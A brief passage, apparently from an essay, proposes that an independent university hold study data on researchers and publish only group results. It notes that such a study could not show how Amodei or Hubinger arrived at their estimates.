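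An independent university would have to hold the data and publish only group results, so that employers could not identify participants. The study would also have to begin before its participants were hired, so it could not show how Amodei or Hubinger arrived at their estimates.
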